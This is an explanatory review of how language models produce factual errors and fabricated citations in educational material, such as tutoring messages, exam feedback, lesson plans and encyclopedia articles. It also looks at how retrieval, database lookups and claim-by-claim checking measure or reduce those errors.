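# Factual errors and fabricated citations in educational text written by language models, and whether retrieval and database checks reduce them

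## How language models write lessons and citations, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. People now use them to produce much of what they once took from textbooks and reference works, including lesson plans, quizzes, explanations, summaries, encyclopedia articles and long reports with bibliographies. The text reads well even when it is wrong. Some of its statements are false, and some of the works it cites do not exist or are about a different subject. These errors are commonly called hallucinations, meaning output presented as fact that is false or has no basis in any source.

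Developers have two main remedies. They can have the model write from documents that a search has just fetched, and they can look up each citation in a database of publications.

American teachers' use of AI rose suddenly and then levelled off. The share using it was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026). By November 2026 it had held steady for a year, according to *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026). The polling firm Gallup similarly found that 59% of school educators used AI tools last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Use varies widely in other countries. OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports an average of about one teacher in three across OECD education systems, compared with around 75% in Singapore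 and under 20% in France and Japan.

Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* found in late 2025 that only 12% of teachers in England had never used AI for schoolwork. Of those who had, 54% used it for lesson planning and 50% for quizzes. But only 14% of teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, nearly all of them for just part of it.

Students use AI more. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates and found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, 61% to have concepts explained and 49% to summarise an article. In the United States, the RAND study *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that 62% of students from middle school to college were using AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% that May, as reported in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns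 grow* (2026).

### Writing by prediction

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (usually by a weighted draw), adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

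Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute the probabilities. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust the weights so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other programs rate well, but the model still writes one token at a time.

A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. This memory is large, but it is not a store of documents. The fact that plants take in carbon dioxide appears in training text in thousands of wordings, and a model will get it right practically every time. The volume and page numbers of a particular article may have appeared only twice, so a model is more likely to get them wrong.

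When a sentence calls for a reference, a language model predicts likely words without looking the paper up. It writes a surname, perhaps "and" with a second surname, then a year. In the bibliography it adds a title that suits the topic, a journal with a fitting name, a volume and a page range. Each piece is a plausible continuation of the pieces before it. For a famous paper, the most probable continuation is also the true one, so the citation is correct. For an obscure paper, or when no suitable paper exists, the model still produces a citation, partly because training has tended to reward a guess over a blank. That citation may be wrong or invented, but it looks the same as a correct one.

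### Five faults in one paragraph

Here is an invented paragraph of the sort a chatbot might write for a biology class, with its two references.

> Plants use light energy to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide. The oxygen they give off comes from the carbon dioxide. Jan Ingenhousz showed in 1779 that leaves produce this gas only in light. According to Hartwell and Brandt (2009), he made the discovery on an overcast morning. Ruben and colleagues (1943) showed that leaves look green because chlorophyll absorbs mainly red and blue light.
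>
> Hartwell, J., and Brandt, M. (2009). Ingenhousz and the green leaf. *Journal of Botanical Discovery*, 14, 88–103.
>
> Ruben, S., Randall, M., Kamen, M., and Hyde, J. L. (1943). Heavy oxygen (O18) as a tracer in the study of photosynthesis. *Science*.

The second sentence is a *factual error*, a statement that reliable evidence contradicts. The oxygen comes from the water. The mistake is easy to make and to believe because carbon dioxide also contains oxygen.

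The detail about the overcast morning is an *unverifiable claim*, meaning that the evidence consulted neither supports nor contradicts it. Someone who checks a textbook and an encyclopedia will find Ingenhousz and the year but probably nothing about the weather. The claim may be true, and a historian with the right letters might settle it, so the label depends on how thoroughly the checker searched.

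Hartwell and Brandt's article is a *fabricated citation*, a citation to a work that does not exist. There is no such journal either.

The paper by Ruben and his co-workers is real, but it came out in 1941, in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. The citation gives the wrong year and journal, which makes it an *altered citation*, one that points to a real work but gets its details wrong. It is also an *unsupported citation*, because the paper has nothing to do with the colour of leaves and so does not support the statement it accompanies. Ruben and his co-workers gave algae water containing a heavy form of oxygen and found that oxygen in the gas the algae released, which showed that the paragraph's second sentence is false.

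A reader has to check whether a statement is true, whether the cited work exists, and whether that work supports the statement. A sentence can pass one check and fail another. For example, the sentence about chlorophyll is true, but its citation is useless. A false sentence can also have a completely accurate reference.

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sort hallucinations differently in *DeanLLM*, a system for reviewing model-written feedback before students see it. They separate output that contradicts the student's submission, output that contradicts itself and output that contradicts outside facts. The sentence about oxygen belongs in the third group. Their scheme has no separate group for citations, which matter less in homework feedback than in a textbook chapter.

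### Writing from fetched passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a collection and gives them to the model to write from. The model still predicts the next token, but the text it predicts from now includes those passages. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a RAG system to answer scientists' questions about their own papers, and it is simple enough to show the four steps.

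The process begins with a query. Their system turned the question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It then added key phrases from the first results and searched again, because a researcher may ask about "noise" when the paper uses "acoustic emissions". A query can prevent an unverifiable claim if it targets the one detail that needs evidence, such as the weather in the Ingenhousz example. But a badly worded query can introduce a factual error. For example, a search for how plants turn carbon dioxide into oxygen already contains the mistake. If no query covers a sentence, the model writes it from parametric memory, and any of the five faults can occur.

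The next step is retrieval, which fetches candidate passages. The system used cosine similarity, (Q · S) / (|Q| |S|), to compare the query's vector Q with the vector S of every sentence in the collection. The similarity is highest when the two vectors point the same way. This step does the most to prevent fabricated citations, because each fetched passage comes from a document that exists. It can also prevent altered citations if the document's bibliographic details are retrieved with the passage and are correct. But if the collection contains a bad web page, retrieval can bring in a factual error or a fabricated reference that the page's author copied from a chatbot.

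Ranking then determines which passages the model receives. Martin-Boyle and her co-workers started with the 12 best-matching sentences and went up to 60, a limit they chose because their model could read only about 8,000 tokens at once. Good ranking would put a passage on pigments above one on heavy oxygen and so prevent the unsupported citation in the invented paragraph. But similarity measures what a passage is about, so a page asserting that oxygen comes from carbon dioxide and a page refuting it will get nearly the same score because they use nearly the same words. If the refutation ranks too low to be included, ranking has helped to introduce a factual error.

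Last, the model writes its answer from the passages. Keeping to their content can prevent factual errors and unverifiable claims, but any of the five faults can return if the model departs from it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that the model in this system often gave wrong author names, journal names and identifiers for real papers, even though it had been told to use only the documents and to cite them. It referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 of a paper with four tables. When asked about "BVI noise", it expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of the paper's "Blade Vortex Interaction", and explained the wrong concept.

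Two details of the set-up weaken this finding. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones. It received each sentence with a paper title, a section heading and an ID number, but apparently without the paper's authors, journal or identifier. If so, the model had to get those from somewhere else, and a program that copied them from a record would have avoided much of the damage.

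### What a database record proves

Scholarly databases hold such records, and many rely on the digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a publication. It begins with "10." and a number for the organisation that registered it, followed by a slash and a string that the organisation chose. An online service turns the code into the article's current web address, so the link still works when a journal changes its website.

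Crossref, a non-profit association of publishers, registers most of the DOIs for journal articles. It stores the title, authors, journal, year and pages that publishers deposit with each DOI, often with the reference list and sometimes an abstract. OpenAlex, a non-profit index, gathers records of several hundred million works from Crossref and elsewhere and links them to authors, institutions and the works they cite. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers more than 200 million papers in all fields, with abstracts for many and full text for some. PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, is narrower. It holds more than 35 million records in medicine and the life sciences, most of them fairly recent, so a chemistry paper from 1941 may well be missing.

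A search for Hartwell and Brandt in any of these should find nothing. That is good evidence of fabrication but not proof, since many books, older journals and local reports never got a DOI or a record. A search for Ruben's title brings up the paper of 1941, close enough to identify the work and different enough to expose the wrong year and journal. (How close a match must be is a choice that every checking tool has to make.)

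A database record identifies a work and shows that it exists, but unless the title makes it clear, nobody can tell from the record that an experiment on heavy oxygen has no bearing on the colour of leaves. To find that out, a person or a program has to compare the sentence with the paper's text. A lookup also can't catch the false sentence about oxygen, because that sentence has no citation. Even a working DOI doesn't prove that a citation is correct, because a model can attach one article's DOI to another article's title, or to a title it has made up.

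### Readers who cannot tell

A plant physiologist would question the second sentence of the invented paragraph, but a twelve-year-old who is reading to learn where the oxygen comes from has no reason to.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues measured this difficulty by building a chatbot for introductory statistics and programming specific mistakes into its answers. Their 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could consult an online textbook and a search engine. Each answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants received a small bonus for using it. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems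 right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

Some participants may have noticed an error and not pressed the button. The errors also directly concerned the topics of the practice problems, so the gap measures how much harm an error does on the topic it affects, not how often real chatbots make errors. Many participants said they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a sensible habit for an expert but nearly useless for a beginner. Others said they assumed the chatbot knew better. The errors hurt performance on the practice problems more among participants with less prior knowledge.

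In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a less wordy chatbot helped learners catch errors of logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on what they learned were mixed.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) distinguishes mistakes that a student notices quickly from convincing wrong explanations that "silently" give the student a false concept. An example of the first kind is feedback that rejects a correct answer because of its currency format. Such mistakes may even help a student who works out what went wrong.

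Students who already know more about a subject have less need to check a model's answers, but they are more likely to do so. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gave university students access to a GPT model while they studied a subject new to them. Of the 158 students who had access to it for game theory, 47 mainly copied its answers, 24 mainly found and corrected its errors, and 7 mainly questioned its replies. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try a problem first, verify answers or correct them. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with what Li's participants said about themselves.

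Citations are harder still to check by eye, even for experts. The ten scientists who tested the question-answering system had 10 to 45 years of research experience and were reading answers about papers they had written. One of them noticed false citation details without prompting, but only because the mistake was in their own name. When given a checklist that named this kind of error, at least five others found examples.

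Teachers who check a model's output before using it in class probably catch many of its errors. But in the OECD's survey, the most common use of AI among teachers who had tried it was to learn about or summarise a topic (68%), and teachers who are still learning a topic may not recognise errors in it. Few schools offer much help with this. Malek Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, surveyed 2,069 American teachers in early 2026 and found that 18% had formal guidance from administrators on using AI, while 34% had no guidance of any kind. Education Week (2026) reports a survey in which 51% of children said that a teacher or their school had told them how to judge information from an AI platform. Stephenson and Armstrong found that the share of British undergraduates put off using AI by the risk of false results had fallen significantly in a year.

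## Errors in lesson plans, tutoring messages, exam feedback and rewritten textbook chapters

In a few studies, experts have read model-written teaching material and counted the mistakes. The error rates range from about one tutoring message in 700 to one piece of exam feedback in 14. The rates differ partly because the models and their tasks differed, and partly because the experts read different material and counted different things as errors.

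### Tutoring messages

Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi report the lower figure in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In May and June 2025 they ran a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. When a student in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. One of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, read each message LearnLM drafted and approved, edited or replaced it before it was sent.

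LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. After the trial, tutors reviewed the other 926 and flagged five errors. One draft, a request for a student's working, gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another had the Chinese characters for "triangle" in the middle of an English message. A third referred to "those three numbers" when there were two. The last two errors involved probability questions: one draft stated that the student had answered "Certain" when the answer was "Impossible", and the other gave option C as 0.3 when it was 0.5.

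None of the five teaches a false rule of mathematics. Most misstate the question or the student's own answer, which the student is well placed to notice, and the stray Chinese text is hardly a factual error.

Google and Eedi report an error rate of 0.1%, which is the five errors divided by all 3,617 drafts. That rate is best treated as a minimum, because the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any mistakes in the 2,691 drafts they approved. They may well have missed some, since a tutor with several chats open reads quickly. In a survey after the trial, 82.4% of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several students at once.

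This minimum is still very low, partly because of the set-up. LearnLM was instructed to ask short guiding questions without revealing the answer, and its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. A question such as "Does this triangle have a right angle?" makes almost no factual claim, so it can hardly be false. Google and Eedi point out that mathematics suits this method because its questions have exact answers, and that the trial is limited evidence for subjects like history or literature.

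### Exam feedback

Exam feedback has to contain many more claims. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* covers a mock exam that 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took in January 2024. GPT-4 commented on their answers to 38 questions. For each comment, it received the question, the student's answer, the scoring guide and the instructor's solution. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the flagged ones. They counted as an error anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, including garbled German words.

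On this broad definition, 167 comments (6.99%) contained at least one error. The rate depended heavily on whether the student had been right. Comments on wrong answers made up 51.82% of the total, and faulty comments on wrong answers made up 5.73%. For right answers the two figures were 48.18% and 1.26%. Dividing one by the other gives the error rate for each group:

wrong answers: 5.73 / 51.82 ≈ 11.1% (137 of about 1,238 comments)

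right answers: 1.26 / 48.18 ≈ 2.6% (30 of about 1,151 comments)

The main reason is probably that a right answer needs little comment. One student who correctly identified the mean, median and mode as measures of central tendency got a few sentences naming the three and offering some praise. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4 had to diagnose the mistake and explain the right method, which meant adding something to the instructor's solution.

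One question asked students to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and from a variable that was 1 if there were children in the household and 0 if there were none. In 30 comments, GPT-4 treated the variable as the *number* of children. For a household with two children, it wrote:

259.02195 + 0.27891 · 2700 − 66.71902 · 2 = 945.3599

The left-hand side comes to 878.64. The figure on the right is what the formula gives when the last term is correctly multiplied by 1. GPT-4 seems to have copied this figure from the instructor's solution and put its own incorrect working in front of it.

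Something similar happened with the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts in a table differ from those one would expect if two characteristics were unrelated. The usual formula compares each observed count O with an expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A shortcut gives the same value without the expected counts. It uses the total N and the row and column totals R and C:

χ² = N · (Σ O² / (R · C) − 1)

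The instructor's solution used the shortcut. In 14 comments, GPT-4 showed the shortcut but explained the usual method, so students read an explanation of a formula that the comment did not show. In both cases, supplying the solution did more to prevent errors in the final answer than in the explanation.

The way the table sorts answers may also explain part of the gap between 11.1% and 2.6%. If "wrong" means that the platform marked an answer wrong, the wrong-answer group would include right answers that GPT-4 rejected, along with its faulty comments on them. In ten comments, GPT-4 rejected "0.3021 euro", a right answer, because the instructor's solution had "30 cents".

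The mistakes were also concentrated in certain questions. Thirteen of the 38 questions produced none, while the children question and one about quartiles accounted for at least 64 of the 167 faulty comments. Without those two questions, the overall rate would have been below 5%, so the 7% rate depends as much on this exam's questions as on the model. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current one would probably do better. Of the students who answered a survey at the end of the course, 93% rated the comments as useful.

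In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) had a model explain why medical students chose particular wrong answers in online biomedical courses. Subject experts rated the quality of the explanations as excellent. The model had the quiz questions, the students' response patterns and the lecture transcripts, which is far more than a single model solution. But it was writing for teachers about a whole class and did not have to judge an individual student's answer, which is where GPT-4 most often went wrong in Munich.

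### Five kinds of mistake

Martin-Boyle and colleagues used scientists' comments on answers about the scientists' own papers to sort errors into 20 patterns in seven groups: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and technical failures. Teaching material needs a slightly different list because it can also include judgments of students' answers.

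The simplest mistake is a *wrong value*. When a scientist asked about test results, the system in Martin-Boyle's study gave differences of under 2% in one comparison and up to 16% in another, but the range in the source paper was 1 to 14%. Readers can find this mistake by checking the paper, but without it they have no reason to suspect one.

*Confused concepts* are harder to spot. One comment in Munich claimed that a median can be estimated for nominal or ordinal data "as long as the data can be ordered". Nominal data, such as eye colours, have no order and therefore no median. Another comment suggested that Spearman's correlation is only for numerical measurements, when it also works for ranks. In Martin-Boyle's study, a scientist asked what a diffractive optic is. The system's answer listed several ways of modifying light, including reflection, refraction and absorption. These are real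 optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. An answer like this sounds more expert than a correct one-line definition.

A *wrong calculation*, such as the one about holiday spending, is the easiest kind of error to catch by machine because a program can redo the arithmetic. Redoing the arithmetic doesn't show whether the formula was the right one to use.

A *false correction* tells a student that a right answer is wrong. GPT-4 made one type of error in 34 comments on the quartile question in Munich. The preceding question had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one. It told one student that the calculation was basically correct but that he or she had "used the wrong table", when the student had used the right one. The schema for scholarly questions has no category for this error because the scientists only asked questions. For a beginner it may be the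 worst of the five, since it contradicts something the student had already understood.

The last kind of error is *omission*. When asked how a set of microphones had been tested before use, the system correctly listed four kinds of measurement but left out the frequency and sound level used for calibration, the equipment and the test environment. The scientists considered the answer misleading without these details. Martin-Boyle and her co-workers classify incorrect and incomplete answers separately because an answer can be either one without being the other, and the remedies differ. Checking an answer against a source will expose false statements, but an omission leaves no statement to check, so finding it takes someone who knows what the answer should include.

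### Lesson plans and quiz questions

Mixing up errors and omissions can make a result look like the opposite of what it is. Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, asked five models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for one-hour high-school lessons on the electromagnetic spectrum. Each model wrote three plans, one for each of three styles of prompt. A script then looked for expected items, such as the equation c = λf and the value of the speed of light, and compared what it found with reference values. It gave each plan a score that Liu calls the Hallucination Index:

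HI = 2 × major errors + minor errors

Liu found no factual inaccuracies in any of the fifteen plans. The script counted each missing item as a minor error, so the models' average scores, which ranged from 2.00 to 2.83, came entirely from omissions rather than hallucinations. A teacher might have left out Planck's constant on purpose in a lesson for a mixed-ability class.

The finding of no false facts is encouraging but weak, because the test covered only one topic, which many textbooks cover, and no physicist read the plans. A script can compare a constant with its accepted value, but it is much less likely to detect a subtly wrong explanation or an experiment that wouldn't work. Some of the models were also released after the stated test date of June 2025. An older study that Liu cites, Powell and Courchesne (2024), did find factual errors and fabricated resources in science lesson plans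 that ChatGPT had written for first-graders.

Experienced teachers have judged lesson plans on a larger scale, but they were asked which they preferred. In *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed 16 mathematics educators 529 pairs of plans without revealing who or what had written them. The educators preferred plans by human curriculum designers to plans by GPT-4 in 58.7% of their judgements, and to plans by a specially trained version of the small model LLaMA-2 in 53.6%. They chose the better warm-up, main task or ending, and the plan they would rather use, so they could have preferred a plan on all of these even if it contained a wrong number.

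Errors are more serious in quiz questions, because a wrong answer key marks every student who knows the material as mistaken. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes the use of generated multiple-choice questions in data science courses. About two thirds of the questions did not meet the instructors' objectives, but a question can be poor and still be factually correct, so this is not an error rate. Some questions were wrong, however. The model had trouble with negative indices, which count from the end of a list, and after receiving the course materials it wrote a question on negative indices with no correct option. It also made up a concept for one question and wrote others with more than one defensible answer. Students still scored significantly better on quizzes after practising with generated questions than after no practice.

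*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about statistics, gives a rough idea of how often answer keys from other sources are wrong. The researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam, and none among the 48 in two other exams. One of the wrong keys gave the wrong order for three sampling methods. It isn't clear whether the mistakes were in the original exam or were introduced when it was copied, but either way, generated quizzes shouldn't be compared with an error-free standard. An answer key is worth rechecking when several good models all disagree with it.

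### Textbook chapters rewritten for each student

Rewriting an existing chapter should introduce fewer errors than writing one from scratch, because the chapter already contains the facts. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) describes Learn Your Way, an experimental Google system built on this idea.

The student opens a chapter and selects a school grade and an interest, such as sports, music or food. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first rewrites the text to that grade's reading level, aiming for a target Flesch-Kincaid score, which is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word. It then rewrites only the passages that suit the student's interest. For example, one student sees Newton's third law illustrated with basketball, while another sees it illustrated with art.

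The system uses this personalised text to make slides with optional narration, a mind map and an audio lesson in the form of a conversation. It also adds timelines, memory aids, pictures and multiple-choice quizzes to the text itself. An error in the first rewriting can therefore recur in the slides, the audio and the quizzes. Some material, including the basketball example and much of the audio lesson, is not in the original. In the audio lesson, one copy of Gemini plays a student who has not seen the chapter and may voice common misconceptions for the teacher to correct.

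To test the system, Google used ten texts from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, on subjects from the Roman economy to the motion of satellites. It adapted each text to three random combinations of grade level and interest, making 30 versions. Three experts in teaching rated each component of each version. For accuracy, they gave 1 if the component was faithful to the source and accurate, 0.5 if it had minor inaccuracies or missed some concepts, and 0 if it had major inaccuracies, contradicted the source or missed major concepts. The experience as a whole averaged more than 0.9 on every criterion. Illustrations scored lowest, although Google had trained an image model specially for them. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that every component averaged 0.9 or higher.

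An average of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the statements were true, because a component with one slip gets the same 0.5 as a component with four. If the raters gave only 1s and 0.5s, an average of 0.9 means that one rating in five was a 0.5, given for a small inaccuracy or a gap. A 0.5 doesn't show which of the two the rater found. If there were no 0.5s, the same average means that one rating in ten reported a serious failure.

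The rating measures whether a teacher who compares the new version with the old one thinks the main ideas have survived. This is useful because rewriting a chapter for seventh-graders could easily lose or distort them. But a rewrite that repeated a mistake from the original chapter would still be rated as faithful. Experts in teaching are also not necessarily experts in immunology or Roman history, so they may miss a subtle error in a new example that can't be checked against the source.

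Google also ran a learning trial, which Heldreth and her colleagues report in more detail. Sixty students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area studied a chapter on adolescent brain development, half with Learn Your Way and half with an ordinary PDF reader. The Learn Your Way group did better on a test right after the session and on another three days later (p = 0.03 for both).

This is evidence about learning, not a test of accuracy. The chapter came from a different publisher and was not one of the ten that the experts had rated. The questions covered a small part of its content, so a false sentence about anything else would not have lowered anyone's score. Students with Learn Your Way could also open the original chapter at any time. They all took the built-in quizzes, and that practice could have raised their scores enough to hide the effect of a few errors.

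### Whole chapters and courses

A limited search found no study in which subject experts checked every statement in a model-written chapter or course. A machine learning textbook published by Springer Nature attracted attention for its fabricated citations, but these do not show whether its explanations are accurate.

In the closest thing to such an audit, a team assessed its own product. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) describes about 3,000 pages of course material on systems of AI agents. People designed the outline, and a model drafted the chapters. The team planned three layers of checking: automatic tests, expert review and a permanent record of both.

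The automatic tests gave an accuracy of 95% on 20 examples (19 of 20), a sample so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The tests also checked consistency between chapters and found no invalid references among 268. Only five of ten chapters met the team's own standard for introducing material in a sensible order. The team writes that the second layer, expert sign-off, is "not yet fully evidenced in execution records". Three learners who studied only this material all passed a professional exam from the chip maker NVIDIA. They evidently learned enough to pass, but the exam could not have revealed errors in pages it didn't draw on.

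The gap in the research matters because a chapter can have faults that a short text can't, such as defining a term differently on pages 3 and 20 or leaving out a topic that later chapters rely on. Expert review also takes a lot of work at this length. The researcher in Munich read 2,389 short comments, many of them nearly identical. A course of 3,000 pages would need specialists in each of its subjects, and they would have to look up whatever they didn't know.

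### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

It is tempting to line up the results and conclude that tutoring messages are 50 times as reliable as exam feedback. The first obstacle is length. Suppose a model gets each statement wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a text of n statements contains at least one error is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each statement has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a message with one statement contains an error 0.5% of the time, a comment with 14 statements about 7% of the time, and a chapter with 300 statements about 78% of the time. The model is equally accurate per statement in all three cases. This is why researchers who check encyclopedia articles often measure errors per claim, a rate that depends much less on the length of the article.

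Even a conversion with this formula would be inaccurate, because errors are not independent. In Munich, one misreading of a table produced 34 faulty comments. In a chapter, one misunderstood concept can introduce errors into every sentence that builds on it, while the next chapter has none. A rate per claim also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a false account of photosynthesis, and it does not count omissions.

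The definition of an error can affect the error rate as much as length does. The tutors in the LearnLM trial flagged five drafts as wrong, but 33.6% of their edits, or about 311, were made to improve "factual or contextual clarity". In one of these, LearnLM's draft was a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 told the student, and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. The researchers in Munich treated feedback that might merely confuse students as an error. If the tutors had done the same and counted all 311 drafts, LearnLM's error rate across the 3,617 messages would have been 8.6% instead of 0.1%, slightly higher than GPT-4's. The 8.6% figure is surely too high, since many of those edits must have improved drafts that were already clear enough.

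## A million encyclopedia articles written from a model's memory

Encyclopedia articles suit counting errors per claim because they consist mainly of plain statements of fact that can be checked against Wikipedia. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 1,008,947 articles from memory, with no search at any stage. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and a version of DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 120,000 articles each. Fees for commercial models and services came to about $3,500 for the whole project. A chatbot with web search switched off produces the same kind of text when a teacher asks it for a handout.

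### How one article leads to the next

The first article was about Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed American military research in the Second World War. For each subject, the model wrote six or seven section headings and then an article under them, with a target of about 700 words. The prompt included an instruction to mark the names of people, places, organisations and works as links, with 50 to 100 links for a famous subject and 15 to 30 for a lesser-known one. Each linked name was a candidate subject for another article.

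The system filtered the candidates in three steps. First, a program merged different spellings of the same name, such as "U.S." and "US". The model then removed anything too general for an encyclopedia entry. For example, it rejected "engineer" from the article on Bush but kept "Office of Scientific Research and Development". Finally, the program converted each remaining name into a vector and compared it with the vectors of subjects already accepted. If the cosine similarity was above 0.90, the model compared the opening words of both articles to determine whether they covered the same subject, as "Deutschland" and "Germany" do. The system merged 1,814 variant names into the University of Oxford entry.

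The system added the remaining names to a queue and worked through them by breadth-first search, covering the subjects one link from Bush before starting on those two links away. There were 58 subjects at one link, 2,344 at two and 507,940 at five. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society, was four links from Bush, by way of the American Educational Research Association.

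This procedure lets the model choose the subjects instead of an examiner. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, but its questions cover only what its makers thought to ask. In LLMpedia, the models' subjects differed widely. Of all the subjects in the first 120,000 articles by each of the three models, only 7.3% appeared in all three sets. However, a model can link to something that doesn't exist and then write an article about it.

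### Checking an article claim by claim

Saeed and Razniewski checked samples of the articles with a method derived from FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), which splits a text into individual facts and marks each one as supported or not supported by Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the search for evidence to Google. FActScore gives the same label to claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention, so Saeed and Razniewski used three labels, following a later system called VeriScore.

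First, another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from the article. Each claim must name the subject and state one fact, without opinion or hedging.

A program then searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so the model's article can't influence what it finds. A search for the claim itself might well turn up a page that repeats the same mistake. The main source of evidence is the subject's full Wikipedia article. In a separate check, the program blocks Wikipedia and takes up to three web pages, preferring 133 trusted sites such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, NASA and *Nature*.

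Finally, GPT-4.1-nano labels each claim "supported" if the evidence states or directly implies it, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "insufficient" otherwise. If the claim is that a school opened in 1920, a source that gives the year as 1850 refutes it. If the source mentions only that the school is in Paris, the label is "insufficient" and the claim counts as unverifiable.

For an article with N claims, of which S are supported, R refuted and U insufficient, the measures are:

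precision = S / (S + R)

true rate = S / N

false rate = R / N

unverifiable rate = U / N

The article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics yielded ten claims. Wikipedia supported four, refuted none and left six undecided:

precision = 4 / (4 + 0) = 100%

true rate = 4 / 10 = 40%

false rate = 0 / 10 = 0%

unverifiable rate = 6 / 10 = 60%

The precision of 100% covers only four of the ten claims. If Wikipedia had contradicted one of the other six, precision would have fallen to 4/5, or 80%, but the true rate would still have been 40%.

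### Fewer confirmed claims further from the seed

In a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles, Wikipedia had an entry for 567 of the subjects. On those, an average of 68.4% of an article's claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski also drew separate samples by distance from Bush:

| Links from the seed | Subjects in Wikipedia | Articles checked | True | False | Unverifiable |
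|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% true rate at one link comes from only ten articles, or at most 100 claims. The rate was lower for the article on Bush himself, at 70%, with the other 30% of claims unverifiable. But the decline continues through the larger samples, so the small sample doesn't explain it.

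The random sample included 433 subjects that Wikipedia has no article on, and the program found usable web pages on 311 of them. For those 311, the true rate was 57.6%, the false rate 0.6% and the unverifiable rate 41.8%.

### Missing evidence or invention?

The false rate hardly changes with distance, while the unverifiable rate rises from 4% to 43%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini is no less accurate on obscure subjects, and that the available evidence doesn't cover many of its claims about them. The article on the annual meeting fits this view, because five of the six unverifiable claims were supported when the judge used web pages instead of Wikipedia. The judge also checks claims against only three web pages or a single encyclopedia entry, and many true facts will be on other pages.

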